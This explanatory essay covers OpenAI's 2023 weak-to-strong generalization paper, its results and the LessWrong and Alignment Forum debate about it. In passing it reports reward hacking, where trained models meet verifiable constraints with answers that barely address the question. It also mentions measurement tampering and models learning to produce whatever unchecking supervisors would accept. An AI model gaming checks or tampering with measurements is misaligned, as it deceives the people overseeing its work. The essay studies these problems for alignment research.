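# How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum received OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong generalization paper

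## What did the paper test, and what did it find?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large AI model, trained on the answers of a smaller and less accurate model, becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published on 14 December 2023. They worked in or with OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. No such systems existed to experiment on, so the paper used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI. Readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites for discussing the risks of advanced AI, then argued over how much anyone can learn from that substitution.

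### Pretraining, finetuning and human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers run it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it is good at guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that contains a great deal of information but can only continue whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that had only been pretrained. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

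Finetuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the developer wants. The labels usually come from people or from a dataset whose correct answers people have already determined.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds people's preferences to this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of requests, then finetuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors also ranked several outputs for the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new outputs,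 the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards outputs that scored highly. The contractors didn't score any outputs in this last step, which is why the reward model's accuracy matters so much to what follows.

RLHF worked well. Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. In 2023, RLHF was the main way to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. By 2026, as Lambert explains, it had become one stage in a longer training sequence, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

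### The problem the authors wanted to study

RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not be able to do this reliably for AI systems much smarter than themselves, so RLHF will not scale to them. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years to solve the problem.

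Burns and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. The reviewer could ask the assistant, but could not check its answer. Developers might still train on this reviewer's feedback without knowing which parts of it were wrong.

It is hard to test in advance how to supervise a model smarter than its supervisor. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, described two kinds of earlier research in a talk a few days before the release, also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. He said that theorists had addressed the future problem directly but had no experiments to correct them, while experimenters had studied problems that current models already show and had mostly passed over the difficulty of supervising something smarter than the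 supervisor. The proposal was to recreate that difficulty by having a small model supervise a large one, on tasks where researchers know the right answers and can check the work of both.

### The experiment, step by step

One of the paper's datasets was SciQ, a collection of science questions. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" turned every question into yes-or-no items, each pairing the question with a proposed answer that was either correct or incorrect. It then split the items into two halves, keeping items that shared a question in the same half.

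The researchers first made the weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model on the first half of the data, using the correct labels. The resulting model could do the task, but not very well.

That model then labelled the second half, which it had not seen. A model can partly memorise its training examples, so its labels on the first half might have been more accurate than its labels on new examples. On the language tasks the weak labels were "soft", meaning the supervisor gave a probability (say, 0.7 that the answer is correct) instead of a yes or no.

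To create the strong student, the researchers finetuned a large pretrained model on the second half of the data, using only the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. They finetuned another copy of the same large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do the task with accurate training data. This copy's score is called the strong ceiling. The researchers then tested all three models on examples for which they had the correct answers.

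The researchers repeated this with many pairings of supervisor and student. Their models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The series did not include the actual GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this series with roughly GPT-2's ability.

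While developing their methods, the researchers checked results against the correct answers many times. A developer with a superhuman model could not do this, and it risks tuning a method to the test. They therefore kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets out of this work.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, the authors used a measure they call performance gap recovered (PGR):

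PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak supervisor's score, "student" is the strong student's score, and "ceiling" is the strong ceiling's score. If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has closed 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor, 100% if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

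PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give 50%, though the student has gained only one point. PGR also doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong. In the first example the student fails a quarter of the test, and those errors could be scattered at random or could fall exactly where the supervisor was mistaken. The second case is much worse for someone hoping to rely on the student's judgement.

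### Why the student might do better than its supervisor

It isn't obvious that the effect should exist. Finetuning trains the student to match its labels, which here come from the supervisor. A student that matched them perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's errors and have a PGR of zero. When Burns asked the audience at the *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* talk what they expected to happen to GPT-4, someone suggested that it would get worse. Burns admitted to conflicting intuitions too.

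Burns and colleagues were hopeful because the supervisor only needs to elicit what the student has already learned in pretraining, rather than teach it the task. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also have some internal representation of whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of the many things the network can already compute is the one wanted, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that.

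"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes an experiment that bears on the elicitation account. It used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity without altering the network. On a subset of the language tasks, probes fitted with correct labels to the untouched large model averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. Finetuning the large model on weak labels before fitting the probes with correct labels raised their accuracy to 78%. So training on flawed labels had made the right distinction easier to read from inside the network, as one would expect if the elicitation account were right. The test isn't clean, though, because the weak labels are correct more often than not, and the large model could simply have learned part of the task from them.

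### Results on language tasks and chess

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls its basic method "naive" finetuning, which means training the student on the weak labels without correcting for their errors. The paper tests this method in three domains.

The first was a set of 22 standard language datasets, covering areas including ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The paper converted them all to yes-or-no tasks, on which guessing would score 50%. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. Even with very weak supervisors and students many orders of magnitude larger, PGR stayed above 20%. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size is the more encouraging trend for the paper's purpose, since it means that a wider gap in ability did not make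 supervision fail on these tasks.

Most people remember that GPT-4, finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovered about half of the gap. That is a fair description of many pairings with large students. But for the most lopsided pairing in the study, the smallest supervisor with the largest student, Burns and colleagues report a median PGR of about 25% under plain finetuning.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested models on chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each prompt listed the moves leading up to a position as text, and the model had to produce the best next move, whereas the language tasks had it judge an answer. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell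 as the student got larger, the reverse of the trend on language tasks.

Finetuning on weak labels also made some of the chess students worse than the same models without finetuning. PGR does not capture this because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's own performance before finetuning.

### Reward models, and the warning about RLHF

The third domain was the closest to how companies train assistants. OpenAI had a private dataset of conversations in which people had compared possible replies and picked the better one, and it had used these comparisons to train ChatGPT's reward models. The researchers trained small reward models on half of the comparisons, used them to predict the preferred reply in the other half, and trained large reward models on those predictions.

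Plain finetuning recovered roughly 10% of the gap, leaving the large reward models little better than the small ones that labelled their data. Even when the two models were fairly close in size, PGR almost never passed 20%. The accuracies plotted for this task all fall between about 60% and 72%, so a tenth of even the widest gap is about one percentage point.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" treats this result as a warning about RLHF. A reward model is trained on labels from people. If the system in training is superhuman, those people are weak supervisors, and the experiment suggests that the reward model will judge outputs about as well as they do, without making full use of what the larger network could detect. Reinforcement learning would then train the assistant to produce outputs that score well by that limited standard. In the example of the million lines of code, the assistant would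 learn to write code that looks right to someone who cannot follow it.

The strength of the warning seems to have been adjusted. The list of findings in the 2023 paper says that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without additional work, while the abstract uses "may". The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), uses "could". When the International Conference on Machine Learning published the work in July 2024 as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), the list of findings also used "may".

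The softer wording fits the evidence better. The authors measured only the accuracy of reward models and did not run the reinforcement learning step, so they did not observe an assistant going wrong as a result. The supervisors were small language models, whose mistakes may differ from those of a person judging work they don't fully understand. The authors list this among several limits to the analogy. They also could not explain why preference data should be so much harder than the language datasets, and left that as an open question. Until someone answers it, it is hard to say whether human supervision of a superhuman model would look more like the 10% case or the 50% case, including for the safety judgements the authors hoped to elicit, such as whether an output is dangerous.

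The researchers found several ways to improve on plain finetuning, but none helped in every setting. On chess they tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one, and so on. Accuracy kept rising with this method, whereas it had leveled off when the small model supervised a much larger one directly. Bootstrapping helped only a little on language tasks and did nothing for reward models. The best method for language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. For reward models, the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations and replies, without the human preferences, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They reached 30 to 40% by also stopping training at the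 best point, but they had to use the correct answers to find that point, which they call cheating.

These results come from 2023 models of the GPT-4 generation, and the exact percentages should not be applied to the systems of 2026. Preference data have remained difficult for the older methods, however. In April 2026, a group at Anthropic that included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, returned to the problem with two small open models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 23%. A team of Claude agents, left to invent and test their own methods, then reached 97% on the same data. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production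 training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

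## Where was the paper discussed, and how was it first judged?

Readers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were discussing the paper within a week of its release, and the busiest period was over by the end of December 2023. The discussion was small. One newsletter writer judged the paper as a whole, a few researchers related it to their own projects, and most other commenters each addressed a single point.

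### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a group blog about clear reasoning. It became one of the main places where people argue about the risks of advanced AI. Anyone can open an account and comment, though moderators review what newcomers write. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum for technical AI alignment researchers. Only approved members can post or comment there directly.

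Members' Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Those replies don't appear on the Alignment Forum unless someone with the right permissions promotes them, so the same discussion can look much shorter there. For example, a December 2024 post called "Gradient Routing" has 150 points and 11 comments in the *Scalable Oversight* index on GreaterWrong, an independent website that displays LessWrong's content, but 62 points and 3 comments in the Alignment Forum's *Scalable Oversight* index. Points come from readers' votes, and experienced users' votes count for more. They roughly indicate how much readers valued a post, though someone can vote for a post without agreeing with it.

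### December 2023

Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, announced it on both sites. His post contained only links to the paper and OpenAI's blog post, and the abstract. A saved copy of the Alignment Forum post shows four comments. In the longest, a reader questioned Burns and colleagues' analogy between their experiment and the supervision of a superintelligent model. A one-line reply recommended Appendix G, where the authors sketch how they might eventually use the technique.

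Another commenter wanted the strong student to run experiments on its supervisor. The student would form competing hypotheses about what the supervisor was trying to label and where it went wrong. It would then write new test cases that could tell the hypotheses apart and were simple enough for the supervisor to label correctly. This would change the setup considerably, since the student in the paper does not choose which examples the supervisor labels.

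The saved copy of a second LessWrong thread has three comments. One reader doubted Appendix G's assumption that researchers can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving hard philosophical questions about human values. Another suspected that pretraining leakage explained much of the result, meaning that the student's pretraining data already included human-level examples of the tasks.

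Ansh Radhakrishnan wrote the most constructive response, *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with help from three researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Scalable oversight means improving the supervisor's judgement, for example by giving people AI help. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor as it is and tries to make the student learn the right thing from flawed labels. Radhakrishnan argued that these are two approaches to the same problem, that researchers should mix them freely, and that anyone testing a technique from one should compare it with techniques from the other.

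In one suggested combination, a person asks the model to criticise two answers, compares them, and records which is better and how confident they are. Developers could then train a reward model on only the confident comparisons, or on all of them with something like the paper's auxiliary confidence loss.

Radhakrishnan also explained why researchers had kept the two approaches apart. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow instructions and take part in the process, and in 2023 models were only just good enough for that. A GPT-2-level supervisor is far too weak for this, but using one let the OpenAI team study a very wide gap in ability. So for the time being, the two approaches needed somewhat different experiments.

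Jan Leike made similar points on his own blog, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023).

Zvi Mowshowitz covered both the paper and Leike's post on 21 December in "AI #43: Functional Discoveries", part of his long weekly newsletter about AI. GreaterWrong lists this roundup with 52 points and 26 comments, but it had about twenty sections, and much of the discussion covered other topics, such as AI companions and how to shut down a rogue AI. One long comment did discuss the paper, and the commenter was fairly optimistic about testing such methods in fields where experts already know the answers, as long as the AI was not deliberately sabotaging the tests.

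The same commenter was planning a post about measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with the measurements people use to check its work. "Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization" appeared on 23 December, and GreaterWrong lists it with 57 points and 10 comments.

These are middling numbers for the site. A 13 December post on AI control, the search for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has 240 points and 26 comments on GreaterWrong. The paper by Burns and colleagues drew far more comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where one thread has 149 points and 201 comments. The top comment in that thread is about whether language models will ever become generally intelligent, which the experiments do not address.

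### The first verdicts

Mowshowitz welcomed the work but remained very sceptical of OpenAI's general approach. He thought the best thing about the paper was that it made this approach concrete, so that any flaws might show up early enough for the company to adjust. After asking around, he concluded that the results were not impressive and should not cause "a substantial update in any direction" on the prospects for aligning superhuman AI.

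He came to see why the team had published it. Earlier descriptions of how a weaker system might supervise a stronger one had been very abstract, and the paper gave a practical example that the team or other researchers could develop into something more exciting. He was happy for the paper to exist as long as nobody took it for more than such an example.

Mowshowitz did not say whom he had asked, or how many people, so this is one writer's judgement with some anonymous support. His guess about the paper's use was good, though, since Wen and colleagues were still measuring PGR with weak supervisors and strong students in 2026.

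On X (formerly Twitter), Leike summed up the reward-model result as "RLHF won't scale", which is blunter than any wording in the paper or the blog post. He also called it great news that researchers could already make measurable progress on the problem. Mowshowitz quoted both remarks and saw little in the experiments to support either optimism or pessimism about the techniques Leike proposed to build on them.

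Part of the disappointment was that the main result seemed predictable. According to the paper, it is not obvious why students should outperform their supervisors. After checking with Leike that the students were pretrained models and had not learned everything from the weak labels, Yudkowsky said he considered the result obvious and was reasonably sure he would have said so in advance. Mowshowitz agreed, and said any substantially different result would have astonished him.

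A result seems more obvious once you have seen it, and at least one person in the audience at Burns's talk had guessed the opposite. Mowshowitz also thought the degree of improvement was hard to predict, and most of the paper measures this. Someone who fully expected the students to improve could still learn a good deal from how much less of the gap they closed as reward models than on the language tasks.

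A commenter under Gao's post was more positive, calling the work a "good paper" even if it showed that the problem was hard. The commenter thought the auxiliary confidence loss might be worth taking the time to understand, and was excited by the idea of a student that could run experiments on its teacher.

These readers disagreed about how much anyone could infer from the paper's measurements about people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, and about whether a first demonstration deserved credit for making the question testable. None of them disputed the measurements.

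### Later threads

There was less discussion after that. *The weak-to-strong generalization (WTSG) paper in 60 seconds* is a neutral question-and-answer summary by someone who had no connection to the paper's authors and was trying to extend its experiments and validate its claims. The writer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the student did well only because it could not simulate the supervisor's labels accurately. In the only comment in the saved copy, a reader speculates that finetuning GPT-4 mostly changes its style rather than its core abilities.

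In 2024, two members of a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, spent a couple of weeks reading and discussing work on weak-to-strong generalization. Their team wanted to know how promising it would be to automate alignment research. The result was *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, which combined an assessment with a reading list.

A year after the paper came out, some readers were still unsure what it had proposed. On 31 January 2025 a user called "cloud" asked, "Is weak-to-strong generalization an alignment technique?" GreaterWrong lists the question with 22 points and one comment. The user pointed out that the paper introduces its setup as an analogy for supervising superhuman AI. But people had come to talk about weak-to-strong generalization as a type of solution, as does Appendix G of the paper, in both cases without a concrete account of what the technique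 would be. The user also asked why a weak model should write the labels if the strong model was not deceptive and could write them itself.

In his answer, Charlie Steiner used "weak-to-strong generalization" for both a phenomenon and the research area that studies it. He thought it was too vague to be an alignment technique, because a developer would still have to say how people were giving demonstrations and how the student AI was using them. He also thought the weak teachers should ultimately be people, even if a trusted weaker AI sometimes helped by generating data.

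Both uses of the term have some basis in the paper. The paper tests methods by pairing a small supervisor with a large student, and the auxiliary confidence loss is one of those methods. It helps to keep the test and the method separate when reading the objections, because the test may still be a good one if the confidence loss fails on some task, and a high PGR doesn't show that the test resembles human supervision.

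The most theoretical later contribution is a November 2025 essay with the same main title as the paper by Burns and colleagues. Its author granted that the method could look like a hack, and expected it to fail once the student was so much stronger than the supervisor that it learned the supervisor's errors too. But the author also saw in it the more general question of what a learner should take from a simple model that captures something true but is unreliable in its details. The author proposed treating the supervisor's labels as weaker evidence than ordinary data and capping their total influence, however many the supervisor produces. The author said this offers no more hope of superhuman performance than the original method did.

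### How far these threads can be trusted as a record

Excluding the measurement-tampering post, the saved threads contain about fifteen comments on the paper or its subject. Some probably come from the same people, since the suggestion that the student should run experiments appears in very similar words under both Gao's post and Radhakrishnan's. Even counting the people who wrote the posts, a few dozen people at most took part. They chose to spend time on websites concerned with AI risk, so their views are a poor guide to what machine learning researchers in general thought of the paper. They may not be typical of the forums' readers either, since most readers don't comment. An argument that only one person made can still be correct, and many of these arguments can be checked against the paper's data.

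Some participants had not read the whole paper. The reader who questioned the analogy had not looked at every section and wondered whether another section dealt with one of the points. The commenter on the 60-second summary had not yet found time to read the paper. Each objection is therefore worth checking against the paper, which may already answer it.

Saved copies of forum pages can also be missing comments. Of two copies of the discussion under Gao's post, one lacks the reply about Appendix G. One copy of the November 2025 essay has a reader's question about an example with coin flips, while another also has the author's answer that the example was confusing. Finding no reply from OpenAI in a thread is therefore only weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI replied. Part of the argument also took place on Twitter, and Mowshowitz's roundup preserves only the exchanges he chose to quote.

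## Is a small model supervising a large one a fair stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI?

The longest comment under Gao's announcement begins with the poor reward-model result, which Burns and colleagues took as a warning about RLHF. The commenter thought someone could just as easily take it as good news. If a superintelligent model trained on people's preferences simply imitates them, at least it isn't treating them as a flawed version of some other, "correct" set and acting on that instead.

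The commenter did think the paper's reading makes sense in one case. People may know broadly what they want from an AI, such as doing a good job and hurting nobody, without understanding how its individual actions lead to that. If they had to choose between two actions they didn't understand, they would choose more or less at random. Their labels would no longer express their preferences, and a model that imitated the labels would learn the wrong thing.

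But the commenter didn't expect anyone to train on such labels. People who knew they were pressing buttons at random would presumably stop and try something else. The obvious alternative was to finetune the model to follow instructions in general, using tasks people understand, and then tell it what they want. The commenter thought this would be "at least a strong baseline", and presumably better than preference data that everyone knows is garbage.

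If all of this is right, the experiment imitates a situation that developers could simply avoid.

### Wrong values or poor judgement

Whether a student should copy a wrong label depends on why the label is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves a program with a security hole in it. The label is the same whether the reviewer wanted the hole or overlooked it. A model that learns to approve such programs has learned what the reviewer wants in the first case, but in the second it has learned to repeat the reviewer's mistake.

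The good-news reading holds when a person's choice determines the right answer, as when someone says which of two jokes they find funnier. A student that "corrected" those labels would be overriding the person. The reading doesn't hold for the security hole the reviewer overlooked, and the commenter accepted this.

Burns and colleagues were thinking of mistakes of judgement. They attribute the bias in their weak labels to the small models' lack of capability, and want the student to learn the supervisor's intent but not its errors. OpenAI's blog post uses the phrase "underlying intent", which suits a person better than a small language model that has no intent beyond the task the researchers finetuned it on. In the experiments, the "intent" is the set of correct labels.

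In the reward-model experiment, those correct labels were choices made by people, and the researchers scored the student on how well it predicted them. A student that imitated its supervisor was therefore failing to predict what people prefer. The supervisor had also been trained to predict such choices, but it did so poorly.

Part of the commenter's doubt remains, though. The commenter asked whether the small model really "had the right values" and merely failed to understand the task. When the task is to predict a preference, poor judgement and different values can produce the same labels. A small reward model that tends to pick the longer reply could be described as bad at telling which reply people like or as preferring long replies, and the labels don't show which description is better. The experiment therefore doesn't include the supervisor the commenter imagined, who is clear about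 the goal but loses track of the complicated means.

The human choices in the experiment also have no clear counterpart when people supervise superhuman AI. If the small model stands for us, those choices must stand for the ones we would make if we judged better. Better judgement would uncover a security hole, but people disagree about whether there is any fact to uncover about what makes a life go well.

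The language datasets might have helped here. Four of the 22 come from a collection called ETHICS and cover justice, deontology (duties), virtue and utilitarianism. In the deontology task, for example, the model reads a request and an excuse and decides whether the excuse is valid. If students had closed as little of the gap on these four as the reward models did, that would suggest that value judgements are the difficult part. But Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their figures, for confidentiality, so outsiders can't make the comparison. Most of the other 18 datasets deal with facts, language or common sense, where a wrong label is simply a mistake and this part of the objection doesn't apply.

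### Labels that are informative but often wrong

The commenter contrasted labels that express people's preferences with labels that are close to random. A lot of supervision falls between the two. For example, a code reviewer may catch some bugs and miss others. In the 2023 experiments, every reward model was at least about 60% accurate at picking the reply people preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

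Labels like these can be useful. If each label is right 65% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 labels on the same question will be right more than 99% of the time. Training a student on thousands of related examples can average out errors in a similar way. If the labels are right exactly half the time, adding more of them won't help.

The averaging also fails if the errors have a common cause. A reviewer who always overlooks the same kind of security hole will still overlook it in a hundred more reviews. In tests with artificial labels, Burns and colleagues found that students recovered well from random errors but much less well from errors that were easy to predict. Labels that are mostly right but consistently wrong about one thing are therefore more dangerous than the commenter's example of someone pressing buttons at random, because a model can learn the mistake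 from them, while it learns very little from random labels.

People also have to notice that their labels are bad before they can stop using them. In the experiments, the small models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which labels might be wrong. Burns and colleagues describe the weak labels as typically well calibrated, meaning that when a small model gave a label a probability of 70%, the label was right about 70% of the time. A person who is wrongly sure that a program is safe gives no sign that the label might be bad.

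Developers can act on the signal where it exists. In preliminary tests on language tasks and chess, the OpenAI researchers kept only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. Discarding the rest helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. The commenter was therefore right about the worst of the garbage labels, but somewhat better labels were worth keeping even though a fifth or more of them were wrong.

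*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later pursued the same idea. It questions whether developers should always train on weak labels and describes a system that leaves out the ones likely to do harm. The system outperformed methods that used every label. This fits the commenter's view only in part, since the system still relies on weak labels for the remaining examples.

Another option is to ask the supervisor for criticism instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers then train the strong model to do as well without seeing the criticism. Even criticism that gave only a general direction for revision improved the answers, as long as it wasn't misleading. People who can't choose between two actions they don't understand might still be able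 to say something useful about them. But someone who doesn't understand an answer may not know whether their criticism of it is misleading.

### Telling the model what we want

The commenter acknowledged that the instruction-following baseline assumes a model trained to follow instructions on human-level tasks will also follow them on tasks beyond human ability. Developers would finetune the model on many different instructions, each paired with behaviour that people can tell is appropriate because the task is within human ability. The commenter thought the assumption would probably hold, because a model that follows instructions except when a task requires superhuman intelligence seemed like a bizarre misfire.

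Less bizarrely, the model could learn to produce whatever a person would accept as following the instruction. On every training example that people judge correctly, this is the same as following the instruction. The two differ only when a person would accept something wrong, which is most likely on tasks people can't check. The training examples can't rule this out, so the outcome depends on how the model generalizes from them.

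The baseline therefore also depends on a form of weak-to-strong generalization. It uses accurate labels on easy tasks, whereas the paper's main experiments use flawed labels on tasks of all difficulties. Leike's example of the eventual goal, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, is closer to the commenter's version. He suggests training a model to tell the truth on questions people can answer, hoping it will extend the concept of truth to questions they can't.

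Burns and colleagues tested something similar in an appendix, under the name easy-to-hard generalization. They finetuned models only on easy examples, with correct labels, and tested them on harder ones. One test used chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did about as well as without finetuning, or slightly worse.

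The results on language tasks were better. Large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test, though adding harder examples generally improved their accuracy. When the researchers had GPT-4 judge which questions were easier and trained on the easiest 30% or 50%, the models generalized very well. The researchers call this result preliminary, since GPT-4's ratings may have been too noisy to separate easy questions from hard ones. Finding the best chess move is also quite different from understanding a request. These tests show that accurate training on easy cases sometimes carries over to hard ones, but they don't show whether it would for instruction-following.

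More recent research shows that models can learn to satisfy a check instead of following an instruction. Developers now often train models on instructions with constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, compared publicly released models before and after this training. The trained models met more of the constraints but gave worse answers. Leading models could even get full marks for responses that barely answered the question.

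*IFDECORATOR* (2025) measured the problem with trap instructions designed to trigger shortcuts. Models took the shortcut 14.53% of the time, and 7.60% after the researchers added a check on whether the response met the intent of the request. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding responses that the original model would have given a high probability based on the request alone.

These experiments used reinforcement learning against a simple program, a cruder method than finetuning on good examples, so they don't refute the commenter's proposal, but they make the misfire look fairly ordinary. The researchers could measure and reduce it because they could tell a good answer from an empty one, which people supervising a superhuman model may not be able to do.

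There is also some evidence on simply asking a strong model for its judgement. Wen and colleagues tuned five baselines by hand, one of which was the strong model with a highly optimised prompt and no finetuning. Most of the five recovered only about 20% of the gap. One method invented by their Claude agents relied heavily on the strong model's unaided answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 75% of the gap on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the unaided answers were much poorer.

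The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem. Wen and colleagues asked the pretrained model to choose between two replies with a single token, and its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they asked badly, since they didn't let the model reason before choosing. All of these were pretrained models, while the commenter meant one already finetuned to follow instructions, which should be easier to ask. Even so, "just ask" has worked well on some tasks and badly on others, so developers would need to know which kind of task they had.

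Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might be hard to instruct. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, Vincent Conitzer argues that such a system would have options that people could not have thought of and that human concepts describe poorly. He imagines ants in charge of obedient humans. When the ants reward humans for killing anteaters, the humans farm anteaters so they can kill more. If the ants allow only actions they can recognise, humans can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies die.

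In the version closest to the commenter's proposal, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. They set up the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, whose members disagree about relativity and space travel for ants. An AI told to maximise human flourishing would have to do the same kind of interpreting. Conitzer's argument weakens the suggestion that people who can't judge particular actions could state their broad goals instead. It is at least as strong an objection to preference labels, which he is not defending.

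### The pointer to Appendix G

In the saved thread, the only reply to the objection is an unsigned pointer to Appendix G. There, Burns and colleagues adopt a plan that Leike and Sutskever proposed earlier in 2023. Developers would first build a model that can automate AI alignment research, and align it well enough to do that work safely. They would use the best methods available at the time, which might include RLHF, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong techniques. They would check the result by trying to provoke bad behaviour and by examining the model's internal workings. The model would then use a large amount of computing power to work out how to align much smarter systems. Weak-to-strong generalization is meant to help align the first model.

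The appendix gives four examples of what developers might try to draw out of a superhuman model:

- whether an AI's behaviour puts people's lives or wellbeing at risk
- whether a statement is true
- whether an AI's behaviour faithfully follows a user's instruction
- whether a piece of code has serious vulnerabilities or is unsafe to run.

If the model's judgements on such questions were robust enough, developers could use them as a reward for training another system. If not, people could still use the model as an "oracle" and question it themselves.

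This answers the first part of the objection. The supervisor is judging whether some code is safe, and a wrong judgment is a mistake even if the supervisor sincerely believes it. Nobody would want a superhuman model to imitate that mistake. The third example also shows that "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" treats faithful instruction-following as something weak-to-strong training might have to produce, while the commenter treated it as a way to avoid such training.

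In the appendix, Burns and colleagues don't explain why people should label cases they can't judge rather than only those they can, and they don't compare weak labels with plain instructions. They come closer in Appendix F, on research methods, where they argue that giving a model examples in its prompt encourages it to predict human text, whereas finetuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it learned it. They therefore expected finetuning to work better on superhuman models. This is a reason not to rely on prompting a pretrained model, but the commenter's baseline also involves finetuning.

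Both sides rely on a similar hope. Burns and colleagues assume that a future model will have concepts such as honesty, and that these will extend to new cases "in the way we would endorse" if we understood everything the model did. The commenter's instruction works only if the model's concept of human flourishing extends in the same way. Both also set deception aside. Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't deceive anyone. The commenter thought that all these techniques would be equally useless on a deceptive model.

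The authors also assume that a moderately superhuman model would be enough to finish the job, giving the example of a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. This somewhat weakens the ant analogy. Conitzer himself suggests that many people working on alignment may implicitly have in mind an AI less far above us than we are above ants. His argument would apply again at the last stage of the plan, when the first model's successors become vastly smarter than it is.

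### Whether philosophy can wait

Appendix G also assumes that hard philosophical questions can wait, namely what people value and how to combine the values of people who disagree. The commenter in the second LessWrong thread doubted this and thought the automated researcher would probably have to solve them itself. That would be a very difficult case of weak-to-strong generalization, and the commenter wasn't sure how anyone would know whether it had succeeded.

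Burns and colleagues claim only that these questions can wait until a reasonably safe AI researcher exists. Even if they are right about that first model, their plan then has it work out how to align arbitrarily more capable systems, and somebody still has to decide what to align those systems with.

Only one commenter answered the challenge. They suggested that the automated alignment researcher might not need to solve these questions if the aim was only to use it for uncontroversial problems "like life extension and making money", and not to reach a "full singularity", meaning runaway progress driven by ever more capable AI. This position is coherent, but it avoids the problem by dropping the last step of the plan in the appendix, and that step was the reason for building an automated alignment researcher.

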